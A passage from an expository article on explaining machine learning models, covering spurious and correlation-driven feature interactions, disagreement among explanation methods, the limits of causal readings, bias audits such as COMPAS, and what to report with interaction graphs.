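But an interaction that is stable across refits may still not be real, because two models can share the same error. Gao and Sun trained pairs of neural networks on additive data, which has no interactions, with 50 inputs. When they set no fixed minimum strength, their test kept an average of 403 of the 1,225 possible pairs of inputs. Both networks had these false interactions, though they were tiny, typically 0.16 per cent of the spread of the predictions.

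Correlated inputs cause larger shared errors. In another simulation, only x₀ and x₁ interacted, while x₂ and x₃ were noisy copies of them, each correlated at 0.9 with its original. In 19 of 20 runs with boosted trees, the test returned the true pair and two false pairs involving copies. The false interactions were about a seventh as strong as the true one. In 56 of 60 runs with neural networks, the test returned only the true pair. Refitting the same kind of model would not have exposed the false pairs, but fitting a different kind would have raised doubts about them.

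### Different explanations of the same model

Explanation methods can give different results even for a single fitted model. Suppose the model contains the term |x₃|^(2|x₄|), where both inputs are independent and uniform between −1 and 1. Averaging over x₃ gives 1/(2|x₄| + 1), which peaks at x₄ = 0. An explanation that uses only one curve per input can add this peak to the curve for x₄ or leave it out. Tan and colleagues found that partial dependence, averaged Shapley values and an additive surrogate all included it, in slightly different ways. They argue that all these allocations are valid and that no measurement can show which is better.

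The methods do differ in how well their curves predict. On loan data, the neural network had an error of 1.91. When Tan and colleagues used the sum of each method's curves as a prediction, the error was 2.35 for the surrogate, 4.31 for partial dependence, 5.10 for averaged Shapley values and 6.04 for a method based on gradients. The surrogate has an advantage because it fits all its curves together to match the network.

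Correlation between inputs makes it harder to assign an effect to one of them. In bicycle rental data, the temperature and the "feeling" temperature have a correlation of 0.988. Tan and colleagues doubled the number of rentals whenever the temperature was between 15 and 18, without changing the rule for the feeling temperature, and retrained the network. The explanation then showed a bump in the curves for both temperatures.

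*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) measures how correlation distorts partial dependence. It adds up a model's partial dependence curves to make a prediction, then checks how much the fit improves when each curve is given its own multiplier. With independent inputs, the fit did not improve, however strong the interactions were. The relative gain in R² was about 1 to 2 per cent at a correlation of 0.3, and 4 to 59 per cent at 0.85.

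In their GRANITE paper, Herbinger and colleagues prove that, with independent inputs, the disagreement caused by interactions can be calculated exactly from Sobol indices. For each input, they take the mean squared difference between its effect with all its interactions and its effect without any. The sum of these values over the inputs equals the output variance times the difference between the sum of the total Sobol indices and the sum of the first-order ones. For the Ishigami function, this is 49 per cent of the variance.

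Dependence between inputs can also make the methods disagree. Besides the term 3x₁x₂, the example model contains x₃ + 2x₄, where x₃ is +1 or −1 with equal probability and x₄ is normal with mean x₃ and variance 1. Partial dependence gives x₄ the effect 2x₄, while conditional averaging gives it 2x₄ plus the expected value of x₃ given x₄. Splitting the data by x₃ makes this extra term constant within each part, so the two methods agree. Splitting by x₂ as well gives four regions with simple explanations.

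GRANITE uses a decision tree to search for regions where explanation methods agree. The result is easier to read, but the agreement concerns only the model. If the model has learned an interaction that does not exist in the world, every method can still describe it in the same way.

### From prediction to causation

Even an interaction that every accurate model contains may not be causal. Suppose 10 per cent of patients have a disease, and each of two symptoms occurs in 80 per cent of patients with the disease and 20 per cent of those without it. If the symptoms are independent given disease status, the probability of disease is 0.7 per cent with neither symptom, 10 per cent with one and 64 per cent with both. The best prediction therefore contains a strong interaction on the probability scale, but relieving a symptom would not remove the disease.

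That interaction disappears on the log-odds scale, but others do not. Suppose the outcome is x₀x₁, where x₀ and x₁ are independent standard normal variables. Let x₂ be a noisy copy of x₀ that has correlation 0.9 with it and no effect of its own, and let x₀ and x₂ be jointly normal and independent of x₁. If the data set lacks x₀, the best prediction from x₁ and x₂ is 0.9x₁x₂. This prediction depends on x₂ only through an interaction, even though changing x₂ would not change the outcome.

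*Variable importance and explainable AI* (Owen, 2022) distinguishes three reasons to call an input important: it affects the outcome causally, it affects the model's output, or omitting it makes the predictions worse. In the last example, x₂ is important for the second and third reasons but not the first. Owen notes that explaining a prediction concerns the second reason.

A causal reading of a decomposition needs support from outside the model. If an experimenter assigns both inputs at random, differences in the average outcome between the groups are due to those inputs, and an interaction in these averages is causal on the chosen scale. Without random assignment, the analyst has to assume that the model accounts for everything that influences both the inputs and the outcome, and high predictive accuracy is not evidence for that assumption.

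Questions about single cases are harder still. Owen contrasts asking whether a drug raises the risk of diabetes with asking whether one patient got diabetes because of it. He also mentions the Tenerife airport disaster, which might not have happened if any one of the fog, the crowding or the communication problems had been absent. When several factors were all necessary, the question of which was the most causal may have no clear answer. A Shapley value would divide the credit among them by a rule, but the division would not be a finding about causes.

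### Describing the model for its own sake

These objections matter less if the aim is to learn what a model does. An insurer's model affects customers whether or not its interactions are real. If the insurer set premiums with one of Gao and Sun's boosted-tree models, owners of new cars in some regions would pay more because of a pattern that a second model did not reproduce. An auditor would want to find that edge because it is probably noise.

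Interactions are especially relevant to bias audits. Using COMPAS data as an example, Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023) warn in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* that a model trained on biased data may learn the bias, while a curve averaged over everyone hides it.

This aim still requires access to the model. COMPAS is proprietary, so Owen and co-authors could not evaluate it at new inputs. They used a Shapley method that compares only real people with similar characteristics, and applied it to 5,278 defendants. The method can assign importance to race even though COMPAS does not use race as an input, because other inputs are related to race. Owen says this can reveal redlining, where a seemingly neutral input stands in for race, but can also produce false positives. The analysis describes how the scores vary among people, not how the program computes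 them.

A description of a model can be wrong even when the analyst has full access to the model. In *There Is No Free Variable Importance*, Hooker identifies two common causes: evaluating the model where it performs badly, and fitting a surrogate to too little data. Either can mislead an analyst about both the model and the process behind the data.

### What to report with a graph

A reader can't interpret an interaction graph without knowing the input distribution and the kind of decomposition used. For the motor insurance example, the caption should state that the analysis crosses the values of two rating factors as if they were independent and takes the other factors from real policies. It should also state that the edges refer to the logarithm of the claim rate, because a reader might otherwise assume that a missing edge means two factors have additive effects on the number of claims.

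The caption should also include a measure of how much the graph leaves out. In Gao and Sun's tests, adding the 12 or so selected pairs to an additive model closed 45 per cent of the gap in predictive performance between that model and the boosted trees. Adding all 36 pairs closed only about half. Some of the remaining gap may come from interactions among three or more factors, and some from the simple way they added the pairs. For a graph that describes the model itself, the corresponding figure is the share of the variance in the model's predictions that is left unexplained. On the bicycle data, Tan and colleagues reduced the error of an additive surrogate from 0.98 to 0.60 by including pairs, but the network's own error was 0.38.

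If readers are to use the graph to learn about the world, they also need to know how stable each edge is. The analyst can refit the model on separate or resampled data and print next to each edge how often it appeared. The edge between vehicle age and brand would be marked five out of five, and the one between vehicle age and region zero out of five. Repeating this with another kind of model helps to find edges that depend on the learning algorithm. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) describes methods that report the range of an importance measure across equally good models, and recommends correcting for the number of tests. Both practices suit edges well, since even nine inputs have 36 pairs to test.
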